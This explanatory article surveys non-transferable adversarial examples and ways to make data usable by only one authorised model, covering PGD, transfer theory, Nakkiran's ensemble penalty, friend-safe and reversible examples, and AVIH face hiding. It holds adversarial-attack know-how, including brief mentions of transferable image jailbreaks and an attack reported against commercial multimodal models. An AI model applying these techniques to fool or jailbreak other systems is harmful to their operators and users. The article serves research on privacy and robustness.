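# Non-transferable adversarial examples and model-specific authorisation

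## What does it mean to tie authorised use to one model?

Model-specific authorisation means preparing data so that one chosen neural network can use it and other networks cannot. Suppose a hospital has a contract with a company whose model sorts chest scans into five diagnoses. The hospital must send the scans out, and it then cannot stop anyone who gets a copy from running it through a different model for a different purpose. The hospital therefore alters each scan before release so that the company's model still gives the right diagnosis but other models get nothing useful from it. The company's model is the authorised model, and every other model is unauthorised.

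Data owners already rely on licences, terms of use and access restrictions, but these do little against a person who ignores them. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) seek a technical way to enforce purpose limitation, the rule that data may serve only its declared purpose, even after the data, such as a shared medical scan, has left the owner's hands. They call the altered data a "ciphertext" for the authorised model, but a footnote explains that this is an analogy and the method is not cryptographic encryption. The method comes with bounds on how far two models' outputs drift apart and measurements of how badly certain other models perform, rather than the argument that a good cipher has about how much work it takes to break.

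### Fooling a classifier

The techniques grew out of research on fooling image classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, so logits of 4.1, 1.3 and 0.2 give a margin of 2.8. When the margin is small, a slight shift in the logits can change the answer.

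A perturbation is a change added to an input. If x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, then the perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and the model receives x + δ. Researchers usually measure the size of δ with either the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it also grows when many pixels change a little.

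An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or chosen answer. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that the changed input stays similar to the original, often so similar that people notice nothing. The standard way to build one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as a repeated step:

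$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here L is the loss, which is high when a model with weights θ predicts the correct answer y poorly. The gradient ∇L shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and α sets how much each pixel changes. S is the set of perturbations the attacker allows, and the projection Π brings the image back within those limits if a step takes it outside.

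If pixels range from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.03 and the step is 0.01, a pixel at 0.50 whose gradient stays positive moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full permitted length. An attacker who wants one particular answer instead takes steps that reduce the loss for that answer.

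Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees, so an attacker has many to choose from.

PGD needs the gradient, and the direct way to get it is through white-box access, meaning the ability to read a model's weights. NIST uses the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. With black-box access, a person can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. An attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it and send them to the target. This often works because many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example built against one model has the same effect on another. Transfer helps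 these attackers, but it is the main obstacle for anyone who wants to affect exactly one model.

Purification means processing an input to remove a perturbation before the input reaches a model. Cropping and JPEG compression are simple ways to try it, and a network trained to remove noise is a more sophisticated one.

### Three uses for an input tied to one model

In the hospital's case, only one model can read the data. The hospital has white-box access to the authorised model and uses its weights to work out a recoding, which it applies to each scan before release. Wang, Ma and colleagues call the result a non-transferable example (NTE). The company runs its model as before and needs no extra software. The hospital keeps secret the numbers it derived from the weights, but the general method can be public. The adversary has recoded scans and a different model, and wants correct diagnoses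 from that model. The hospital succeeds if the authorised model is about as accurate on the recoded scans as it was on the originals and the adversary's model is not. By design, people cannot read a heavily recoded scan either, so a radiologist has to work from a clean copy that never leaves the hospital.

A company that has trained an expensive model faces a different problem, which is how to recognise it later. It can use a fingerprint, a test input whose answer identifies a model or its copies. *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) considers two situations. In one, a thief prunes a stolen model, deleting many of its weights to make it smaller, and passes it off as original work. In the other, an owner who has put a model on a cloud service wants to check that nobody has tampered with it or swapped it. The owner holds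 the original weights and a set of test inputs with their expected answers, and needs only to query the suspect model.

Pruned copies must still give the expected answers, and unrelated models must not, or the owner will accuse an innocent party. Wang, Wang and colleagues combine these requirements in a Uniqueness Score, which is the percentage of expected answers from the pruned copy minus the percentage from an unrelated model. If a pruned copy gives 90 per cent of the expected answers and an unrelated model gives 20 per cent, the score is 70. The owner's needs conflict somewhat with the cloud customer's, because a fingerprint that survives pruning may also survive the tampering that the customer hoped to catch.

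In *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy*, Chen and Wu (2018) train a network that performs well only on inputs perturbed by a "transform module". The owner gives the module to authorised users, and everyone else feeds in ordinary images and gets poor answers. Chen and Wu consider three kinds of pirate: one who only copies the network, one who has raw inputs and guesses at the perturbation, and one who has obtained pairs of raw and processed inputs and trains an imitation of the module. The owner succeeds if accuracy stays high for users with the module and low for all three pirates.

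Xue, Sun and colleagues (2021) make this closer to a login in *ActiveGuard*. Each user receives a single adversarial example as a credential, and an added layer returns random answers to anyone who has not submitted a valid one. They worry about attackers forging these credentials. Both schemes give permission to a person in order to protect the model, whereas the hospital needs to give permission to a model in order to protect the data.

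### Too sensitive, or not sensitive enough

An ordinary adversarial example depends on a model that reacts too strongly to a small change. A model can also have the opposite fault. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines both, using f₁ for the classifier under attack and f₂ for a reference judge, such as a group of people. An attacker starts from an input x on which f₁ and f₂ agree and produces x′.

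| | Classifier f₁ | Judge f₂ | Typical change to the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type II attack (the usual kind) | answer changes | answer stays the same | small |
| Type I attack | answer stays the same | answer changes | large |

One example uses a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.64 per cent test accuracy. A Type II attack adds a faint disturbance to a "3" so that the classifier labels it 8, although people still see a 3. A Type I attack changes the 3 into a real 8, which the classifier still labels 3. The names come from statistics, where a Type II error is a false negative and a Type I error is a false positive.

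Tang and colleagues trace the two attacks to different defects. A Type II attack shifts a feature that the classifier relies on but that has nothing to do with the true answer, while a Type I attack is possible when the classifier ignores a feature that does matter. They show the second defect in a toy problem, where a network must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 100 dimensions and have radii of 0.8 and 1.0. The network has only 90 hidden units, so after a suitable rotation it ignores ten of the coordinates, yet it misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 random test points. If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in the ten ignored coordinates, changing each of them to √(0.36/10), about 0.19, raises its squared length from 0.64 to 1. This moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the network's output.

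*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the two faults algebraically for a linear classifier, written as a matrix A. The largest singular value of A is the greatest factor by which A stretches any direction, and it governs how much harm a small perturbation can do. Blindness depends on the smallest singular value and on the null space, the set of directions that A sends to zero. In general, the largest singular value does not determine either of these, so a model can be oversensitive in some directions and blind in others. Curing one fault also does not cure the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found that defences against small-change attacks made models worse at noticing changes that alter the true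 class.

To recode a scan, the hospital adds a large perturbation along directions to which the authorised model hardly responds, and relies on other models being insensitive to different directions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, show that a linear layer with n inputs and a smaller number m of outputs ignores at least n − m independent directions, so a perturbation along those can be any size without changing the output. They call such perturbations harmless, report that they usually do not transfer, and propose using them to hide data and to identify models. A recoded scan is not quite a Type I attack in the sense of Tang and colleagues. In their example a 3 really becomes an 8, whereas recoding hides the patient's diagnosis without changing it.

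Unlocking relies on a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. In Chen and Wu's scheme, a small perturbation changes the model's answer from useless to correct, and ActiveGuard's credentials are ordinary adversarial examples. Fingerprints may or may not rely on this sensitivity. Those of Wang, Wang and colleagues do, because they use PGD, but they start from a random image, so there is no original for the result to resemble.

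A non-transferable adversarial example fools one chosen model and leaves the others unaffected. A non-transferable example (NTE), as in the hospital's case, has a similar name but the opposite effect, because one chosen model still reads it correctly and the others do not.

### The goal in numbers

Wang, Ma and colleagues state what a recoding has to achieve with two tolerances, ρ (rho) and γ (gamma). Let M(f; X) be the average accuracy of a model f on data X. Write f* for the authorised model, f′ for an unauthorised model trained for the same task, and X̃ for the recoded data. The recoding is (ρ, γ)-model-specific to f* if, for every f′,

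$$M(f^*; X) - M(f^*; \tilde{X}) \le \rho$$

$$M(f^*; \tilde{X}) - M(f'; \tilde{X}) > \gamma$$

In an invented example, the hospital sets ρ at 0.03 and γ at 0.40. The company's model diagnoses 94 per cent of the original scans correctly and 92 per cent of the recoded ones. The 2-point loss is within ρ. Two rival models get 30 and 50 per cent of the recoded scans right, so they trail the authorised model by 62 and 42 points, and both gaps exceed γ. If a third rival scores 55 per cent, its gap is only 37 points, less than γ, so the recoding as a whole fails the definition.

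The second condition compares the rival's score on recoded data with the authorised model's score on that data, not with the rival's own score on clean data. The recoding therefore counts as a success against a poor rival that scores 50 per cent with or without it. Chance also limits the gap. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, guessing scores 50 per cent, so if a hospital's authorised model scores 92 per cent, a rival that guesses cannot be more than 42 points behind. Because both conditions concern averages, a recoding can satisfy them while a rival still diagnoses many patients correctly.

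"Every" is also too strong if taken literally. A copy of the authorised model with one weight changed very slightly is a different model, and it will read the scans just as well. The definition makes practical sense for separately trained models.

If recoding moves the authorised model's list of logits by a distance r, the difference between any two logits can shrink by at most √2 · r, so a scan with a larger logit margin than that keeps its answer. At a margin of 2.8, any shift below about 1.98 is safe. Wang, Ma and colleagues use this to bound ρ by the share of inputs whose margins are too small, plus a small allowance for an unusually large random perturbation. They have no matching bound for γ. They prove that, under certain conditions, an unauthorised model's outputs move further than the authorised model's, but outputs can move a long way without changing the top class, so the accuracy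 gap has to be measured.

### Who is trying to read the data?

In the threat model of Wang, Ma and colleagues, the adversary receives only recoded data and does not know the exact recoding settings. The owner has no access to the adversary's model. The adversary may purify the data with standard preprocessing, within a fixed limit on computation or queries. The threat model does not cover people who can run the authorised model. An employee of the company could feed it recoded scans for a purpose the hospital never agreed to, and the model would still diagnose them correctly.

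The *general adversary* has another model of any design, such as a competing company's own scan reader. The *transfer-match adversary* has a model with the same architecture as the authorised one but different weights. A research group could get one by training the same published design from scratch. This case tests whether the protection comes from the authorised model's weights or only from differences between designs. If only the design mattered, anyone who learned which one the company used could build a reader.

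The *adaptive adversary* may start from either position, then adapts its pipeline to the recoded data. It can learn a preprocessing step aimed at this recoding, fine-tune its model, or retrain one from scratch. To train directly on recoded scans, it needs some labelled with the correct diagnoses, which a data broker with access to patient records might well have. Results against this adversary deserve the most weight. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that their inventors tested against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke. It recommends testing against attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

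## Why do adversarial examples usually transfer, and how can one be made that does not?

Whether an adversarial example transfers depends heavily on how the attacker builds it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built examples on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and tried them on other networks. A basic attack, which repeats small gradient steps much as PGD does, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6 per cent of 1,000 images. The same images fooled VGG-16, an older network of a related kind, 36.5 per cent of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a different design, only 7.5 per cent of the time. The attack with the best average in the comparison fooled VGG-16 98.8 per cent of the time and the vision transformer 90.6 per cent of the time.

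These figures count any wrong answer. Transfer is rarer when the attacker wants other networks to give one particular wrong answer. One method that always produced the chosen answer on ResNet-50 did so only 6.2 per cent of the time on VGG-16, although another method reached 80.5 per cent.

### Overlapping directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues gave an early geometric explanation of transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They measured how many different directions lead from an input to a wrong answer. For a small perturbation r, the loss rises by roughly g · r, where g is the gradient. Suppose an attack succeeds if it raises the loss by at least a fraction α of the largest rise possible for a perturbation of its size. Then about 1/α² directions at right angles to one another succeed, provided the input has that many dimensions. If a fifth of the largest rise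 is enough, there are 25 such directions.

They tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 5. In a pair of fully connected networks, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions fooled the network being attacked, and 24.87 of these also fooled the other network. In a pair of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the network being attacked, and 2.24 of these also fooled the other. The researchers weren't trying to avoid transfer, but many of the directions they found fooled only one network in the pair.

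They also measured how far an input has to move in the direction of an attack before a model's answer changes. That distance averaged 1.64 for one network, and the distance for a second network differed by only about 0.32 in either direction. A perturbation of size 5 is much larger than either distance. Attackers usually overshoot like this, which helps their examples transfer.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model ignores them, but a quadratic model can multiply them and identify the digit from the sign of the product. Before the change, more than 60 per cent of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations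 that fooled one did not fool the other.

### Shared features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that separately trained networks have the same weak directions because they learn the same predictive but brittle patterns from the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is above zero on average, and robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker applies the worst small perturbation to each input. Training rewards any useful feature, including non-robust ones that people cannot see.

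The main evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from deliberately mislabelled pictures. The researchers perturbed each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures looked almost unchanged and the labels looked wrong. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still got 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures right when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7 per cent when every class had a fixed wrong partner. Normal training gave 95.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10.

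The fixed version is the stronger evidence because the visible content of each picture points consistently to the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on it would do badly on the test. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled pictures perturbed against a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50. Five designs is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if transfer comes from shared features.

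*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers are largely useless to self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. Networks trained in different ways may therefore share fewer non-robust features than Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest, though the question remains open.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers do not agree on what causes adversarial examples. They favour superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can change one by slightly changing many others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested a version of this on an artificial task. Transfer rose from 5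 to 98 per cent as the models' arrangements of features became more alike. On either account, an attacker who wants to avoid transfer has to avoid exploiting what the models have in common.

### Removing what two models share

A small linear example shows how to make an adversarial example that does not transfer. Each image has three pixels, and a score above zero means "cat". Model A computes 2x₁ + x₂ and model B computes 2x₁ + x₃, so both use pixel 1, but only A uses pixel 2 and only B uses pixel 3. An image with every pixel at 1 scores 3 with both models.

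An ordinary attack on A moves the image against A's gradient, a = (2, 1, 0). This also lowers B's score, because both models use pixel 1. To prevent that, the attacker removes from A's gradient the part that lies along B's gradient, b = (2, 0, 1):

$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b = (2, 1, 0) - \frac{4}{5}(2, 0, 1) = (0.4,\ 1,\ -0.8)$$

| Perturbation | ℓ2 size | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
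| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary attack on A: (−1.6, −0.8, 0) | 1.79 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Shared part removed: (−0.89, −2.22, 1.78) | 2.98 | −1 | 3 |

The new perturbation still lowers pixel 1 a little, but it raises pixel 3 just enough to keep B's score at 3. To change A's score as much as the ordinary attack does, it must be larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Here c is 0.8 and the factor is 5/3. When c is 0.99, the factor is about 7, and if the gradients point the same way, no perturbation of this kind exists.

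Protecting B does not protect every other model. Suppose model C computes 2x₁ + x₄ and also starts at 3. C does not use pixel 3, so raising that pixel cannot offset the change to pixel 1, and C's score falls to 1.22. The attacker can do better by using ten models like B, each with a different pixel of its own. In the average of their gradients, pixel 1 has a weight of 2 and each private pixel has a weight of only 0.1. If the attacker removes the part of A's gradient that lies along this average, the attack barely changes pixel 1. A still falls to −1, but C, which the attacker never used, falls only to 2.64.

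### Nakkiran's construction

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, applied this idea to real networks. He wanted to show that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single classifier and contain no useful features at all. His method needs a target network f, an image x of true class y, a wrong class y_targ, and an ensemble, which is a group of other classifiers f₁, f₂ and so on for the same task. It repeats the following step:

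$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x_t - \alpha\left(\nabla_x L(f, x_t, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla_x L(f_i, x_t, y)\right]\right)\right)$$

The first term is the gradient of the target network's loss on the wrong class. Stepping against it raises the target's confidence in that class, as in an ordinary targeted attack. The second is the average gradient of the ensemble's loss on the true class, and stepping against it keeps the ensemble's answers correct. As in PGD, α is the step size and Π keeps the total perturbation within the limit ε. "Friend-safe" examples similarly aim to fool an enemy's model but not a friend's.

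If brightening a pixel lowers the target's loss on the wrong class, the target's gradient at that pixel might be −0.5, and an ordinary attack would brighten it. But if brightening it also pushes the ensemble away from the true class, the ensemble's gradient might be +0.8. The two gradients sum to +0.3, so the method darkens the pixel instead.

The ensemble has little influence at first because Nakkiran used cross-entropy loss, which is nearly flat when a network is already confident in the right answer. The early steps are therefore close to those of an ordinary attack. The ensemble's influence grows once the other networks become less confident in the right answer.

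He also describes a variant that subtracts the ensemble's average gradient towards the wrong class from the target's gradient. This variant is closer to the linear example and works well for small perturbations, but the version above is easier to optimise for larger ones.

Nakkiran trained one ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 as the target, and ten more from different random starting weights as the ensemble. He then tested the adversarial examples on another newly trained ResNet18 that was not used to make them. Each attack took ten steps, and the perturbation was limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, or 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

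| Limit | Method | Target gives the chosen wrong class | New network gives the same wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| ℓ∞ | With ensemble penalty | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| ℓ2 | Ordinary PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| ℓ2 | With ensemble penalty | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The penalty almost eliminated transfer and lowered the attack's success rate on its target by at most one percentage point. The last column counts only cases where the new network gave the attacker's chosen class. It omits how often the new network gave the right answer, which matters for the stricter goal of leaving other models unaffected.

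### Bugs or features?

Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with his own examples. He perturbed every training picture towards the next class on the list and gave it that class's label, so an adversarially perturbed cat was labelled "deer". He trained a new classifier on these pictures, tested it on unperturbed ones, and scored its answers against both the true labels and the shifted labels.

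| Limit | Method used to perturb the training pictures | Matches the true label | Matches the shifted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞ | With ensemble penalty | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 | Ordinary PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2 | With ensemble penalty | 2.8% | 70.8% |

After training on ordinary adversarial examples, the classifier predicted the true labels better than chance, as Ilyas and colleagues had found. When trained on the non-transferable ones, it mostly learned to label images of cats as deer, apparently because the perturbations contained no learnable information about real deer.

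Nakkiran concluded that whether an attack finds features or bugs depends on the method used, and that bugs are plentiful. He also built an artificial task to show that bugs can arise without any brittle features in the data. A network had to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 until it fitted 99.9 per cent of its training labels, including wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

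In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing bugs alone will not remove adversarial examples. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer. His examples did not transfer, and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. When the team added this result to their earlier plot of learning against transfer, it fell on the trend line.

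The two sides therefore disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that ordinary attacks exploit features that many networks share, and that an attacker can find perturbations that avoid those features. Anyone who wants to affect only one model needs perturbations that avoid the shared features.

### How different can the other model be?

The new network in Nakkiran's test had the same architecture as the networks in the ensemble and was trained on the same pictures, so the ensemble was unusually good at predicting its behaviour. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the input pictures made to attack some of these networks worked about as well or slightly less well on the others. Networks this similar share many weaknesses, so an attacker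 can use an ensemble of them to find fairly precisely which weaknesses to avoid.

Nakkiran's results do not show how a network of another design would respond. It might be harder to fool, since basic attacks transfer poorly from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer. But it might also rely on a feature that the target uses and the ensemble does not. In the linear example, a model that uses pixel 2 as A does would give the wrong answer even though all ten ensemble models stay correct. The same could happen with a network trained on different pictures. An owner who cannot inspect a rival's model could include several designs and training sets in the ensemble, but cannot be sure that they cover the features the rival's model uses.

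Transfer is harder to avoid when the other model is a copy of the target. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that compute the same function but arrange their internal values differently. Any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both, so an adversarial example that fools one also fools the other. But if the second network's internal values are a random rotation of the first's, the effect of a change made directly to those values carries over only by chance. Its average strength is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of internal values. With 4,096 internal values, that is just over 1 per cent.

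Lightly modified copies fall between these cases. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions during training. Attacks on the internal values of one version regularly worked on others, but similar attacks mostly failed between independently developed models. The average cosine similarity of internal values was above 0.9 between fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independent models. Nakkiran did not test modified copies of his target model, but examples built for the target would probably still work on them.

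### Transfer among newer models

The networks in the 2017 and 2019 experiments were tiny by current standards. Attackers have since found ways to make transfer far more reliable, including against large commercial models. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built examples against up to 64 classifiers at once. The success rate on other classifiers rose with the logarithm of the number used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Liu and colleagues use an ensemble to find and exploit what models share, whereas Nakkiran uses one to avoid it. A larger and more varied ensemble might therefore also make non-transferable examples more selective, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

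Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report an average attack success rate of 77.1 per cent on ten leading commercial models that accept both images and text. Two earlier methods that used the same substitute models averaged 36.2 and 44.0 per cent. Giving the models more reasoning effort did not reliably defend against the attack.

Transfer results also vary with the type of model and the aim of the attack. In 2024, two groups failed to transfer image jailbreaks, which are pictures that make a model comply with harmful requests, between models that combine vision and language. Gupta and colleagues attribute this failure to the component that converts a picture into internal values for the language model, because its output differs greatly from one model to another. When they attacked those values directly, using only the language model, the attacks transferred.

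In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer rates of 91.1 to 93.4 per cent among vision transformers and 72 to 82.4 per cent among convolutional networks. A hospital that used ordinary adversarial examples to disrupt one vision transformer would probably disrupt others too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 models and found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks, made it a better source of transferable examples. An adversarially trained model may therefore be a poor starting point for an example meant to affect only that model.

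These results do not show whether model size itself increases transfer, because the stronger results also come from better attacks. Gupta and colleagues leave the question open, but cite research suggesting that internal representations become more alike as models grow. If the models' responses to their inputs also become more alike, an attacker will have to remove more of the gradient to avoid affecting other models, and will need a larger perturbation to change the target model's output.

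## How were inputs first made that only chosen models could read?

Nakkiran wanted to know why classifiers fail. Two years earlier, Kwon, Yoon and Choi (2017) had also tried to fool one classifier while sparing another, but for a practical purpose. *Friend-Safe Adversarial Examples in an Evasion Attack on a Deep Neural Network* proposed adversarial examples for a battlefield where both sides use image classifiers and an army might want to mislead the enemy's without confusing its own. Later designs moved from fooling one known opponent towards the hospital's goal of data that only a chosen model can use.

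### Friend-safe examples

The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) gives the loss for a face-recognition version that Kwon and others published in 2019:

$$L_T = L_{friend} + L_{enemy} + L_{distortion}$$

L_friend is low when the friendly classifier is right, L_enemy is low when the enemy classifier is wrong, and L_distortion is the distance between the altered picture and the original. A program alters the picture, gets the losses from both classifiers, and adjusts the picture again to lower the total. Nakkiran's method has much the same structure but uses an ensemble in place of the friendly classifier.

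*Friend-safe evasion attack* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. On both, the examples always fooled the enemy classifier, and the friendly classifier always classified them correctly. When the attack aimed for one chosen wrong answer, the distortion was 2.18 on MNIST and 49.02 on CIFAR-10. When any wrong answer would do, it was 1.54 and 27.61. The perfect scores are less surprising given that the method adjusts each picture using feedback from the same two classifiers.

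The method's main limitation is that it depends on this feedback. Calculating L_enemy requires the enemy's classifier, and the survey lists the face version as a white-box attack. The hospital has no such access to unauthorised models. The loss also does not cover any third model. Because the method keeps the distortion small, a third classifier may well read the picture correctly, and so can a person. A friend-safe example therefore reliably shuts out only the enemy model it was built against.

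### Hiding the perturbation inside the picture

A social network may run classifiers over photographs to learn about the users who post them. Users could upload adversarial examples to prevent this, but those who also rely on the site as a backup would lose the clean originals. *Reversible Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by storing the perturbation inside the picture, so that the original could be recovered.

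Liu and colleagues used reversible data hiding, which puts a message into an image so that a program can later extract the message and restore every pixel exactly. One simple kind shifts pixel values to make room for the message. Suppose four pixels have the values 100, 103, 100 and 101, and the message is a 1 followed by a 0. The program first raises every value above 100 by one, which gives 100, 104, 100 and 102 and leaves the value 101 free. Each pixel at 100 can now carry one bit, by moving to 101 for a 1 or staying at 100 for a 0. The result is 101, 104, 100 and 102. To reverse this, a program reads the bits from the pixels at 101 and 100, sets those pixels back to 100, and lowers every value above 101 by one. Liu and colleagues used a more efficient method that borrows from data compression.

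The user adds a perturbation δ to the photograph x to make an ordinary adversarial example, then hides δ inside it and uploads the result. To get the photograph back, the user extracts δ, restores the adversarial example exactly, and subtracts δ.

Hiding the message changes the picture a second time, which can weaken the attack. Liu and colleagues tested three attacks on VGG-16 using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time before the hiding step and 95.8 per cent afterwards. The success rate of DeepFool, which pushes an image just over the nearest boundary between two classes, fell from 98.8 to 84.2 per cent. The rate for an iterated gradient attack with a tight limit on the perturbation fell from 48.5 to 28.4 per cent.

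Stronger perturbations cause a more basic problem, because they take more data to describe and a picture can hold only a limited amount. *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a panda photograph for which a strong Carlini–Wagner perturbation needed 316,311 bits. The picture could hold only 114,986, so exact recovery was impossible.

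Their alternative disguises the original photograph as its own adversarial example. It cuts both pictures into blocks and pairs blocks whose pixel values vary by similar amounts. It then shifts the brightness of each original block and rotates it to match its partner. The picture only has to store the instructions for undoing these steps, which came to 105,966 bits for the panda. At the same attack strength, the new method fooled the classifier Inception-v3 with 94.8 per cent of 5,000 photographs, against 55.0 per cent for the older one. It did worse with the DeepFool attack, whose perturbations are so slight that the stored instructions disturb them.

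In both versions, who can use the photograph depends on the recovery procedure. Yin and colleagues' method needs only the altered picture, so anyone who knows the algorithm can recover an ordinary photograph that any model can read. An owner could encrypt the hidden data first, but then a conventional secret key would control access to the clean picture. The altered picture keeps out only the models that the perturbation happens to fool. Both groups measured this on a single classifier.

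### Noise that one model recognises as a face

*Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) came much closer to the hospital's goal. Its method, Adversarial Visual Information Hiding (AVIH), turns a photograph into an image that looks like noise to people, but that one authorised model, called the service model, reads almost exactly as it reads the original. The idea comes from the Type I attack of Tang and colleagues.

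AVIH's main application is a cloud face-recognition system that stores a gallery of reference photographs. When a new photograph arrives, the service model turns it into a list of numbers, called features, and the system finds the gallery picture with the most similar features. Anyone who steals an ordinary gallery can see every face in it. With AVIH, the gallery holds only noise-like images from which the service model extracts the features of the original photographs. The owner doesn't have to retrain the service model or alter the new photographs.

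To hide a photograph x, the method looks for an image x′ that minimises

$$L_{AVIH} = L_t + \lambda L_v + \mu L_g$$

where λ and μ set the weight of the second and third terms. For faces, L_t is the squared distance between the service model's features for x and for x′, so lowering it keeps the face recognisable to that model.

L_v removes what people could see. For red, green and blue separately, the method slides a 4 by 4 pixel window across the image, adds up the values inside it at each position, and measures how much these totals vary. In a portrait, the totals are low over dark hair and high over a bright forehead. Making the totals more equal removes the outline of the face. Su and colleagues also tried maximising the distance between x and x′, but this changed the colours and left the outline visible.

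L_g, the squared distance between x and G(x′), lets the owner recover the photograph. G is a second network, called the key model. Su and colleagues trained it only to reproduce its input, so ordinary noise should come out as noise. AVIH adjusts x′ until G turns it into the original face instead. The hidden image therefore depends on the quirks of both the service model and the key model.

The search starts from random pixels and takes hundreds of gradient steps. In one test, 800 steps took 43 seconds per batch, and the recovered pictures scored 0.91 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Stopping after 100 steps cut the time to under six seconds and the similarity to 0.72.

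Su and colleagues tested four face-recognition models on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs. The models had to pick out 12 people from a gallery with 12,878 pictures of other people.

| Service model | Accuracy with the original gallery | Accuracy with a fully hidden gallery | Accuracy when a different model reads the hidden images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaFace | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0% (ArcFace) |
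| ArcFace | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0% (AdaFace) |
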